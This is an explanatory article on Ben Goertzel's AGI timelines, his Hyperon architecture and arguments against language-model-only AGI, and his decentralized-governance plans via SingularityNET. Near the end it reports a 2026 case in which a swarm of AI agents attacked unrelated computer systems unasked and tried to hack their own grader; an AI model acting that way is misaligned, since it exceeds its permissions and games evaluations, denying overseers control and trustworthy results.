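# Ben Goertzel on the Theories of Everything podcast: AGI timelines, Hyperon and decentralized AI

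## Who is Ben Goertzel, and when did he say AGI would arrive?

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. AGI means AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as broadly as a human, though researchers dispute exactly where the threshold lies. In 2023 he appeared on two episodes of Theories of Everything, a podcast about physics, consciousness and AI that Curt Jaimungal runs from Toronto. According to GBH's *Curt Jaimungal*, the show has 500,000 subscribers, and its guests have included Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose.

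The first episode, Theories of Everything's *Ben Goertzel* (2023), came out on 4 April and lasts 81 minutes. It is a lecture that the podcast filmed at MindFest, a conference at Florida Atlantic University. The podcast lists it as "AGI is 5 Years Away!", while Video Highlight's *Ben Goertzel*, a machine-made summary of the video, gives the title as "The Unstoppable Rise of AGI". The titles may not be Goertzel's own wording. The second episode, released on 17 October 2023, is a conversation of about two hours with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach.

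Goertzel told Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, that he has been interested in thinking machines since the early 1970s. He found *The Prometheus Project* in a used bookstore and read the physicist Gerald Feinberg's prediction of machines smarter than people within a few decades. He earned his doctorate in mathematics because the AI of the day bored him, then started a company, Webmind, and published the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he dates to 2005. He was also director of research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, sponsored some of his AGI work, though he has long disagreed with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how dangerous AGI would be.

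His main technical project is OpenCog, open-source software for building AGI. The current version, Hyperon, is a rebuild. Since 2017 he has led SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services. He also heads the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, according to Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity*. Goertzel is therefore trying to build the AGI he forecasts, and he told Shapira that he expects to get there before the big companies do.

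### What counts as AGI

Goertzel has been relaxed about defining AGI, the event he is forecasting. Theories of Everything titled one chapter of the MindFest lecture "Definition of 'intelligence' doesn't matter". He made a similar point that November on The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, where he compared AGI to life, which biologists study without an agreed definition.

He did go through some candidates on that show. The most exact comes from Shane Legg, who once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They score an agent π by how well it does across every computable environment μ:

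Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Goertzel considers this weighting somewhat arbitrary, since a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A bigger problem is that humans would score terribly, because the formula covers a vast range of tasks they are very bad at, such as finding their way through an eight-dimensional maze. He also doubts that the purpose of minds is to pursue rewards, since people readily drop one goal and take up another. He is therefore drawn to David Weinbaum's idea of open-ended intelligence, which describes minds as self-organizing systems that both preserve and transcend themselves.

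To judge when AGI has arrived, Goertzel has used a plainer threshold. In early 2024 he told John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that he meant machines with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". In the same interview, he defined superintelligence as an AGI significantly more intelligent than the whole human species at its best. That is a very high bar, whereas many writers use the word for any AI far more capable than humans in essentially every respect.

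Goertzel also has a practical test, the Robot College Test, which came up in the last chapter of the lecture. He had described it in *New Scientist* in 2012. To pass, a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes in the same way as the human students, and earns a degree. The test is appealing because a degree takes years and requires many abilities. The robot has to follow a lecture, remember it next term, work with classmates and find the right room. A model that aces the final exam has done only part of this. The test could also underrate an intelligent machine, because one with clumsy hands might fail a chemistry lab for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

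### The forecasts, by date

In the mid-2000s Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Shapira remembers one from the 2007 Singularity Summit, which would put AGI at about 2017 if people tried hard enough. The title didn't include a probability.

The "five years" figure comes from Goertzel's April 2023 lecture, headlined "AGI is 5 Years Away!" Theories of Everything describes him as arguing that AGI *could* arrive within that time, which is a much weaker claim than the headline. The best record of the odds he gave is The Jim Rutt Show of 14 November 2023. Rutt recalled that Goertzel had earlier put the chance of AGI within five years at fifty-fifty and asked whether he still did. Goertzel raised it to about 60–40 in favor.

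A few months later he gave Koetsier a range of three to eight years, which works out at 2027 to 2032. In October 2025 his estimate was about 2029. In the 2026 debate he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, though AGI might come as early as 2027 or as late as about 2032.

Goertzel's later forecasts have been steadier than those in his mid-2000s talks. In 2026 he gave the same range of dates for AGI as in early 2024. Compared with the odds he gave Rutt, which imply a better-than-even chance by late 2028, his central estimate has slipped by perhaps a year. When GPT-5 Pro came out in August 2025, he called it "a remarkable technical achievement" but said it was not AGI, TechRadar reported in *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*.

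### Where 2029 comes from

The 2029 date comes from Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil collected data on the growth of computing power, fitted curves to it and extended them. According to Goertzel, the curves showed that an ordinary desktop machine or server would roughly match a human brain in capability by 2029. Kurzweil then assumed that the software would catch up.

The forecast depends heavily on that assumption, because a hardware curve can be used to predict when a brain's worth of computation becomes affordable, but not when somebody will know what to run on it. Goertzel rejects the idea that scale is enough. He told Shapira that "you can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems", and he thinks AGI needs more than today's large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. He takes a looser argument from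 Kurzweil, that better computers let researchers try more kinds of software, and one kind or another will lead to AGI. He allows that it could even be scaled-up language models. His date could therefore be right even if he is wrong about the method, but this also means that AGI in 2029 would do little to support his own approach.

The condition "if we really, really try" made Goertzel's forecast hard to prove wrong, because when AGI didn't arrive in 2017, he could say that nobody had tried. When Shapira suggested he had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that the species "certainly didn't" try, because the people who controlled the resources weren't willing to until ChatGPT got their attention. Now trillion-dollar companies are aiming at AGI and governments are writing policy for it.

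This seems fair as history, and Shapira conceded the point. It also gives the old forecast a start date. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so ten years of really trying, counted from then, would end in late 2032, the far end of Goertzel's current range. If anything, it should take less than ten years, since computers are much better now than in 2007. So the claim can now be tested, at least in one direction. If there is still no AGI in 2033, after a decade of effort on this scale, it will be hard to believe that a decade would have been enough in 2007. Success by 2029 would prove less, because it might have depended on chips and data that nobody had in 2007.

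Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 how much effort people would make, if everything depended on effort. Goertzel answered that the curves already reflected it. Investors put a lot of money into a technology only after it has proved itself, and past data on computing reflects that habit. He thinks the industry could have made much better chips if it had put in more effort in 1995. This explains why the surge of investment after 2022 hasn't led him to bring the date forward. But his answer assumes that the habit would also hold for software that nobody had yet written, which no curve of chip performance can show.

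### From AGI to superintelligence in a year

Goertzel disagrees with Kurzweil about how fast AI will advance after it reaches human level. Kurzweil expected the singularity, the point at which your laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species, in 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI. Goertzel expects a "significantly superhuman" system six to twelve months after the first human-level one, and a "way superhuman" system a year or two after that.

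Goertzel starts from the premise that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Evolution did not make the cheetah the fastest runner that physics permits, and he sees no reason it would have made the human brain the best possible thinker. The physical limits on storing and processing information are many orders of magnitude beyond what a brain does.

Goertzel expects a human-level AGI to improve itself in stages. It would be at least as good at programming as people are, so it could rewrite its own software. He thinks this would make it ten or a hundred times more efficient on the same machines, because existing software, such as Linux and everything that runs on it, is wasteful. Meanwhile it would start adjusting chip factories to make hardware that suits it better, for perhaps another hundredfold gain after a year or two. Along the way, it might also invent a new kind of hardware.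 He told Koetsier that, unlike the first successful flying machine, each version of the AGI would help build the next.

The main reason this would take even six months is that the AGI might be careful. Goertzel says that if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron, he would go slowly for fear of messing himself up. He hopes an AGI would be as cautious, but worries that an arms race between governments would push it to hurry.

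I'd want him to defend the step from efficiency to intelligence.

A system that uses its hardware a hundred times more efficiently can think a hundred times faster or run as a hundred copies at once. That could produce a mind well beyond the human level or only many fast human-level ones, depending on how much extra computation helps with hard problems. Some of those problems also require waiting for an experiment to finish or a factory to retool, and Goertzel's schedule for new chips allows time for that.

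### Three predictions in one talk

Goertzel's MindFest lecture mixed together three predictions that can come true separately. One was about AGI itself, and the chapter list names the other two as "The 5-year Turing test" and "GPT will make 95% of jobs obsolete". Goertzel told Rutt that language models might well pass a Turing test and still never amount to AGI on their own.

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If the prediction was that a machine would pass within five years, it came true early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. However, *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* points out that there is no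 precise agreement on what counts as success. The chapter title could also mean a Turing test that *lasts* five years. That would be far harder, and no model released since the lecture has been around long enough to take it.

Goertzel admits that his jobs prediction surprised him. He used to think that only AGI could have such a broad economic effect. By early 2024 he was telling Koetsier that AI might make 80, 90 or 95% of human jobs obsolete without AGI, because most people are paid to do things that someone has already shown them how to do. He said "might", although the chapter title uses "will", and he set no date.

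The closest thing to a direct measurement is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large increase in thirteen months, in the direction Goertzel predicted. But it is still far from 95% of jobs, because more than half of the projects fell short, the index leaves out all physical work, and a job is usually more than a series of separate projects.

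The five years Goertzel gave for AGI in the lecture end in April 2028, so nobody can judge that prediction yet. It looks much less eccentric than it did. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than matching one really smart human, and an earlier date than Goertzel's 2029. But this is also a forecast, based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the agreement doesn't show that Goertzel is right.

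### Did GPT-6 Astra get there first?

Some people think AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Within days, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, went further and declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

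Goertzel's own AGI Society responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed. Astra did remarkably well on some of them, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar game worlds without instructions, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its results on practical work were more uneven, with 72.6% on one test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

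Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the setup. It got 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. You could see the adapter as compensating for a weakness in the model, or as simply letting it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, and expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization.

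The AGI Society found that Astra's results are evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody has directly tested it on others and no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The Society also refused to credit Astra with work by related models. That same week OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. Goertzel promotes a rival system, so his Society has a stake in the outcome, though the scores it relied on came from OpenAI and ARC Prize.

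Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of human cognition. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory especially weak. Goertzel's standard, a really smart human on a good day, is higher. The Robot College Test, which the Society lists as the Robot Student Test, is even harder to pass quickly because a single semester takes slightly longer than the three months Astra had been out by December 2026.

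## Why does Goertzel think AGI needs more than language models?

Goertzel's date for AGI doesn't depend on any one method, but he firmly rejects relying on language models alone. Five months after the MindFest lecture, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he concluded that incremental improvements to language models will not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He still expected them to make good components of a system built around something else.

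Goertzel was writing about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so many of his examples are now out of date. He expected this, and said he cared less about what any one version got wrong than about the pattern of failures across this class of models.

### The case in 2023

Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text. Goertzel argued that this is why they make things up and why they are dull. The true answer to a question is probably the most likely continuation if many people have written it down, but if nobody has, something false that resembles a true answer may be more likely. When one user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists, it gave five, all invented. Similarly, the most likely next line of a poem is rarely the best one. Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a beat poem about the beauty of failure, without rhymes or stanzas, but it used stanzas anyway. He compared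 its attempts with Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure" and called them "pompous-middle-schooler tedium".

He thought both faults came from poor grounding, meaning that the model doesn't connect its words to the things they describe. In an interview some months before the lecture (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 072*), he gave an example he credited to Gary Marcus. Asked how to get a big table through a small door, a language model suggested using a table saw. A table saw is a bench with a blade sticking up through it, and is no help with a door. According to Goertzel, the training text included carpentry manuals that explain this, so the model had the information but matched the words without identifying what sort of object they referred to.

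Goertzel described evidence against his view. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal map of the board. He answered that an Othello board is tiny and the games cover it thoroughly, whereas text covers only parts of the real world.

Goertzel argues that errors compound in multi-step reasoning. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of twenty steps will be entirely right only about 36% of the time, and one plausible error can ruin everything after it. He wrote that it felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on the transformer, the network design behind language models, would reach the human level at this kind of reasoning, by which he meant the level of PhD research.

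Goertzel called this an intuition, and some of the evidence was already changing. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord stumped GPT-4 by asking for a number n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. (Any non-prime, such as 4, works because a false premise implies everything.) By September, GPT-4 with a tool for running code got it right. Another group raised GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems from 54% to 84% by having it write programs to check its own answers.

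The chatbots of 2023 also had nothing like people's memory of their own lives, which people use to decide what to do next. Their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, didn't change after training. Goertzel described an exchange in which GPT-4 kept factoring a large number wrongly and never inferred from its failures that it couldn't factor numbers that size. He doubted that adding a store of past conversations would be enough, since a mind also uses its memories to revise its goals.

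A later model could stop making these mistakes and still fail Goertzel's test, because he cares how it avoids them. In November 2023, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, he predicted that engineers could mostly fix hallucination without any big advance in architecture. One trick is to reword a question many times and see whether the answer stays the same, since invented answers tend to vary. He thought this would be great for products but no help with AGI, because people avoid the problem differently, by checking what they imagine against their sense of reality.

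### Three routes to AGI

Theories of Everything lists a chapter of the MindFest lecture called "The 3 routes to AGI". These are very probably the three paths in Goertzel's earlier essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI", which grew out of a walk with Joscha Bach. The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 072* lists them as cognition-level, brain-level and chemistry-level approaches.

The brain-level route is to simulate a brain in much more biological detail than today's neural networks do. Their artificial neurons are crude, and they learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals backward through the whole network. Goertzel considers this completely unbiological. But he admits that neuroscientists don't know much about how the brain does complex reasoning, so there isn't a design to copy.

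The chemistry-level route starts at a lower level, with a soup of small programs that rewrite one another. Some act as catalysts that make other rewrites easier, and a group of programs that help produce each other can persist and grow. Notes on Goertzel's algorithmic chemistry trace the idea to Walter Fontana's experiments in the 1980s. One pattern can easily take over the soup, so Goertzel wants a rule that strengthens a pattern when it appears occasionally and suppresses it when it appears too often. According to the notes, nobody before his current effort had tried any of this even at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

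Hyperon takes the cognition-level route, which copies what a mind does, such as remembering, reasoning and paying attention, without copying the brain tissue that does it.

### How Hyperon works

Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge in the form of a graph. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two nodes, say "Sam" and "frog". Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues explain in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that a link in the Atomspace can also join other links. The system can therefore store "Tom doubts that Sam is a frog" by connecting Tom to the whole statement about Sam. Nodes and links can also carry labels, such as probabilities.

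The same graph also holds programs, which the team writes in its own language, MeTTa. MeTTa's basic operation is to look for a pattern and fill in the blanks. If the Atomspace contains `(Sam is a frog)`, `(Tom is a cat)` and `(Sophia is a robot)`, a search for `($x is a robot)` returns Sophia. General rules work the same way. If the graph contains the rule that any human is mortal, a query about what follows from Socrates being human returns that he is mortal.

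Blanks can appear in the stored rules as well as in the query, so information can flow in both directions. In one of the team's examples, a program says that Fritz croaks and eats flies, that anything that does both is a frog, and that frogs are green. The program returns true if asked whether Fritz is green. It can also work backward from a request for something green and return Fritz, whereas an ordinary function in a language like Python only runs forward.

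MeTTa can also add and delete parts of the graph, including parts of the running program. Alexey Potapov, one of its main developers, says the team didn't build Hyperon as a Python library because the system couldn't reason about its own rules if they were in Python code outside the graph. Goertzel had once decided that AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because he had seen people spend thirty years on the language and never get to the AGI. He changed his mind because the team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed.

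This flexibility can make MeTTa code hard to understand. The language has no special keyword for defining a function, so a definition looks like any other statement, and a programmer can rename its parts until nobody can tell what it was for. To illustrate this, Adam Vandervorst, another developer, rewrote a simple rule about numbers as `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`.

### One inference, step by step

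Facts about the world are rarely certain, so Hyperon includes a probabilistic logic, called Probabilistic Logic Networks or PLN. Its deduction rule takes what the system knows about A and B, and about B and C, and estimates how A relates to C:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) · P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) · [P(C) − P(B) · P(C|B)] / [1 − P(B)]

Suppose A means "croaks", B means "is a frog" and C means "eats flies". 80% of croaking animals are frogs, and 90% of frogs eat flies. Of all the animals in the graph, 20% are frogs and 30% eat flies. If you hear an animal croak, how likely is it to eat flies?

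The croaking animal could be a frog that eats flies, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or it could be one of the 20% of croakers that aren't frogs. For those, the rule uses the share of all non-frogs that eat flies. Fly-eaters make up 0.30 of all animals, and fly-eating frogs make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which leaves 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 for fly-eaters that aren't frogs. Non-frogs are 0.8 of all animals, so 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15 of them eat flies. The probability that the croaking animal eats flies is therefore 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

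This assumes that once you know whether an animal is a frog, knowing that it croaks doesn't help you predict whether it eats flies. In symbols, P(C|A,B) = P(C|B), and the same holds with "not B" in place of B. With this assumption the system needs only a few numbers, but the assumption can be badly wrong. If every croaker that isn't a frog is a toad, and all the toads eat flies, the right answer is 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92. A long chain of deductions can accumulate such errors, so Goertzel's complaint about compounding errors applies to his own logic too. The advantage of PLN is that each step is in the graph to inspect, and a program that learns about toads can go back and correct the deduction.

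### How the parts are meant to help each other

Besides logic, Hyperon uses evolutionary search, which generates many small programs, keeps the ones that do best at a task, and varies and recombines them. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace describes this as Goertzel's engine for creativity. Another process spreads attention through the graph so that the system focuses on the parts relevant to the problem. Neural networks, including language models, connect through what the team calls a Neural Space, which supports the same kinds of query as the Atomspace. Translation between English and MeTTa lets a language model and the graph query each other.

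The team calls the way these parts cooperate cognitive synergy, meaning that when one method gets stuck, another takes over the problem. For example, to find out why some of the frogs in a pond have gone quiet, a language model could first turn field reports into statements in the Atomspace. Logical reasoning then chains the statements together but finds no rule that separates the quiet frogs from the noisy ones. Evolutionary search tries thousands of small programs until one sorts the frogs well, perhaps by water temperature. Because that program is also part of the graph, logical reasoning can combine it with the statements about temperature from the reports and assign a probability to the explanation. Goertzel also suggests training the language model on such conclusions, written in English.

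This approach depends on the parts working together at a useful speed, and their record so far is not encouraging. When Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected the previous version of OpenCog to a deep-learning library, OpenCog ran much more slowly than the library, which is partly why the team started again. Goertzel conceded in 2023 that nobody had yet built a symbolic system that was both general and large, or shown that one could ground common sense in a large body of data.

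By then even OpenAI's products were hybrids, in which language models called image generators and calculators. Goertzel therefore told Rutt that the real disagreement is over which component should be the hub. OpenAI uses language models, whereas he would use the Atomspace and put language models around the edge.

### The conversation with Bach

Bach was a natural person to argue with about this because he wrote *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, about a cognitive architecture driven by motives. Goertzel had recommended the book to Rutt, as Rutt recalled in *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*. On their walk, by Goertzel's account, Bach asked him whether he really didn't think people could beef up existing neural networks into AGI. Bach wasn't sure, but he was more inclined to think they could. Goertzel thought it would work only if people brought in whole new architectures.

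The October 2023 Theories of Everything episode discussed whether language models are a step back from AGI. In his writing from that autumn, Goertzel took a middle position. He quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calling them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but didn't go that far himself. He was impressed by abilities that emerge in large models, especially learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. But he wrote that "not all emergence is created equal" and that what emerges when a model writes a poem has little in common with what goes on in a poet's brain.

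That is probably true, but it is a weaker argument about AGI than it looks. Goertzel had told Rutt he would be happy for an AGI to reach general intelligence in a different way from people. If so, being unlike a brain counts against language models only when it makes them fail at something.

The two men also discussed Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A transformer on its own doesn't have it. Michael Hahn showed that a transformer can't handle certain nested structures unless the network grows with the input. But Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with an external memory it can read and write could imitate a universal computer without any change to its weights. Goertzel accepted both results but didn't base much of his argument on either, since most of the tasks that language models were failing in 2023 need far less than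 universal computation. He was right not to, because Turing-completeness means that some set of instructions would make the system do the job, not necessarily that training would produce it.

Goertzel and Bach hold different theories of consciousness, but neither theory makes it an obstacle to AGI. Goertzel is a panpsychist, meaning he thinks experience in some elementary form is present in everything. He took a good deal from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who treated raw experience, physical reaction and relationship as separate categories and so thought it a mistake to explain experience in terms of the other two. Bach is a functionalist, who thinks consciousness is something a mind does. According to Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a 2025 talk, he described it as a process that makes mental states cohere and that people need early in life in order to learn. He thinks language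 models don't have it and only reproduce the way people talk about it. In a passage reproduced in *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, he also allowed that machines might never need this sort of consciousness because they could get the same results by brute force.

### What the proofs of 2026 did to the argument

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checked version. The conjecture, from 2002, is about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get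 bigger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with what Goertzel wrote about reasoning and creativity. He had used PhD research as the standard for human-level reasoning, and solving a famous open problem is well beyond an ordinary PhD. He had also said that language models mostly recycle their training data. But that data can't have contained a construction nobody had thought of, and it would have pointed toward the wrong exponent.

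Goertzel replies that such systems are no longer just language models, because they add verifiers, memory and loops that let the model act, look at the result and try again. He has a point about the verifiers. If errors compound, something has to catch them, and a proof checker does that reliably. Pairing a language model with a proof checker is close to the mixture of neural networks and formal logic that he has recommended for decades. The reliance on proof checkers also suggests that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nothing can check each step.

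But the reply doesn't defend his 2023 claim, because *Generative AI vs. AGI* also rejects hybrids that attach other tools to a language model, as long as the model supplies most of the intelligence and does the coordinating. The paper lists external memory, better tool use and continual weight updates as upgrades that the big companies would probably make over the next few years. Goertzel told Rutt that a language model with all sorts of extras still wouldn't get to human-level AGI. And a proof checker can only reject bad constructions, so something else has to come up with good ones.

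This reply changes Goertzel's claim. In 2023 he said that systems built around language models couldn't do research-level reasoning, which was wrong, at least in mathematics. He can still say that they aren't enough for AGI, which also requires a lasting memory, goals of its own and learning on the job, since a proof is little evidence about any of those. He had already moved some way in this direction by October 2024, when he titled a post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, released the month before, "GPT o1 -- A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI".

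One of his own tests supports the same conclusion. In 2023 he and his colleagues had built an app that finds background music for advertisements, using a language model to turn a plain description into search terms. He wrote that a system that could build such an app from a one-sentence request would be a step closer to AGI, at least in app design. Coding agents now do jobs of that kind, though he had also said that building such a system might not take a breakthrough.

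### What Hyperon has to show

Goertzel's remaining objection about learning explains his interest in predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation. In a predictive-coding network, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbor and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. Because these corrections are local, the network doesn't need a separate training phase in which errors travel back through every layer. In principle it could keep learning while in use, so its weights would no longer be frozen. It would also fall outside the class of models he rejected, since his 2023 definition exempts those that replace backpropagation with a significantly different method. The main difficulty is making predictive coding work as well as backpropagation in very large networks.

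He also has a working agent, OmegaClaw, which came up in his 2026 debate with Shapira as a practical case of alignment.

Hyperon's published results are much more modest than the ambitions for it. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues could point to short MeTTa programs like the one about Fritz, a formal account of how the language works, and Jonathan Warrell's compact implementation of a set theory in which sets can contain themselves. They wrote that MeTTa still needed a lot of work before a human-level AGI could use it to reprogram itself. Hyperon has since produced nothing on the scale of the Unique Games proof. Goertzel could fairly say that OpenAI has had vastly more money and computing power, and that language models also looked unimpressive until somebody scaled them up. But that only shows that Hyperon hasn't been tested at scale, which isn't evidence that it would work.

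## Would decentralized control make AGI safer?

Goertzel wants the first AGI to run on a worldwide network with no central owner. He got the idea from the early web, which let machines all over the world work together without anybody in charge. He argues that an AGI built this way would be safer than one that belongs to a company or government.

People use "decentralized" to mean several things. Open code is software that anyone can read, copy and change. Distributed hardware means that the software runs on many computers in different places. Dispersed ownership gives many people a financial stake, and shared governance gives many people a say in what the system does.

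A project can be decentralized in some of these ways but not others. A company can run its model in data centers on four continents and still make every decision itself. It can also give the model away and still decide alone what goes into the next one. In a network with a hundred thousand owners, three might hold most of the votes.

### How SingularityNET works

SingularityNET is a marketplace for AI services. According to DEXTools' *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?*, a developer lists a service in a public registry, and a buyer picks it, pays in the network's digital token and receives the model's output. The network records these steps on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement so that none of them can secretly rewrite it.

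Goertzel's larger idea is that AI agents can also be buyers. Suppose a biologist has a thousand hours of recordings from a pond and wants to know which frogs have stopped calling. She asks an agent that isn't good at identifying frog calls, so it hires one that is. That agent hires a third to remove the traffic noise. Each agent pays the one it hires in tokens and gets a result back, and the biologist receives one answer. She might never see a token, because Goertzel told Shapira that a customer could pay a subscription in dollars, perhaps $500 a month for a professional account, and the system would convert it to tokens.

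Some of these payments would be tiny, and someone would have to settle the dispute if the third agent returned unusable output. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel listed micropayments and dispute settlement among the things agents need from a blockchain.

SingularityNET launched its first token, called AGI, in 2017 and kept some to pay developers. In 2024 it joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and the three agreed to merge their tokens into one called ASI. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". CUDOS, which supplies distributed hardware, also joined, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI* on The Jim Rutt Show. Ocean withdrew in October 2025, leaving Fetch.ai, SingularityNET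 and CUDOS in the alliance.

The marketplace already exists, but the alliance is still building the network that Goertzel wants to run an AGI on, a blockchain called ASI:Chain. Its contracts will use MeTTa, Hyperon's language. The alliance unveiled a test version for developers at Web Summit in Lisbon, Robotics and Automation News reported. Goertzel expected the main chain around the end of 2026, and in early December it apparently hadn't launched.

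He is also setting up an organization called OpenBGI, short for "open beneficial general intelligence", to bring in more people and computing power. He describes its two parts in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. A foundation will hold the open-source code and govern the mission, under terms he wants to make irrevocable. OpenBGI Labs will handle the commercial work through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics.

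Goertzel says this is how OpenAI should have been set up. He thinks OpenAI became a commercial company attached to a nonprofit "with no money and no teeth", and he wants both halves of OpenBGI to have money and staff. He says he wouldn't trust any one party with the first AGI, himself included. But when he spoke to Shapira, he was still working out the agreements between the halves, which would have to stop the business side from taking over once a lot of money was involved.

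### Would many owners give an AGI better goals?

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel worries about AGI systems that pursue narrow goals, such as maximizing one company's profit or one military's success. He thinks an AGI would be much less likely to end up with a goal like that if thousands or millions of different people helped to build and govern it.

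One problem is that an AI can do things none of its owners wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a 2026 case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Giving OpenAI more owners wouldn't have prevented this unless the new owners had also trained or watched the agents better.

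Goertzel thinks his network would be easier to monitor. Hyperon's logical reasoning leaves steps that people can read, and on an open network thousands of outsiders could read them. But a single company could also build a system with readable reasoning and let outsiders inspect it. And OmegaClaw, his current agent, still relies on ordinary language models for many of its abilities, so those parts are as hard to inspect as any other language model.

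Having many owners also doesn't guarantee that many people decide. Suppose a network counts votes by tokens, one investor holds 30% of them, and the holders of only another 10% vote. The investor casts three quarters of the votes and wins every time. Goertzel concedes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that big holders can take control of this kind of governance. He wants ASI:Chain to give weight to reputation as well, and to have a constitution that limits what even a majority can do. He calls this a design goal and says he and his colleagues don't yet have a proven solution.

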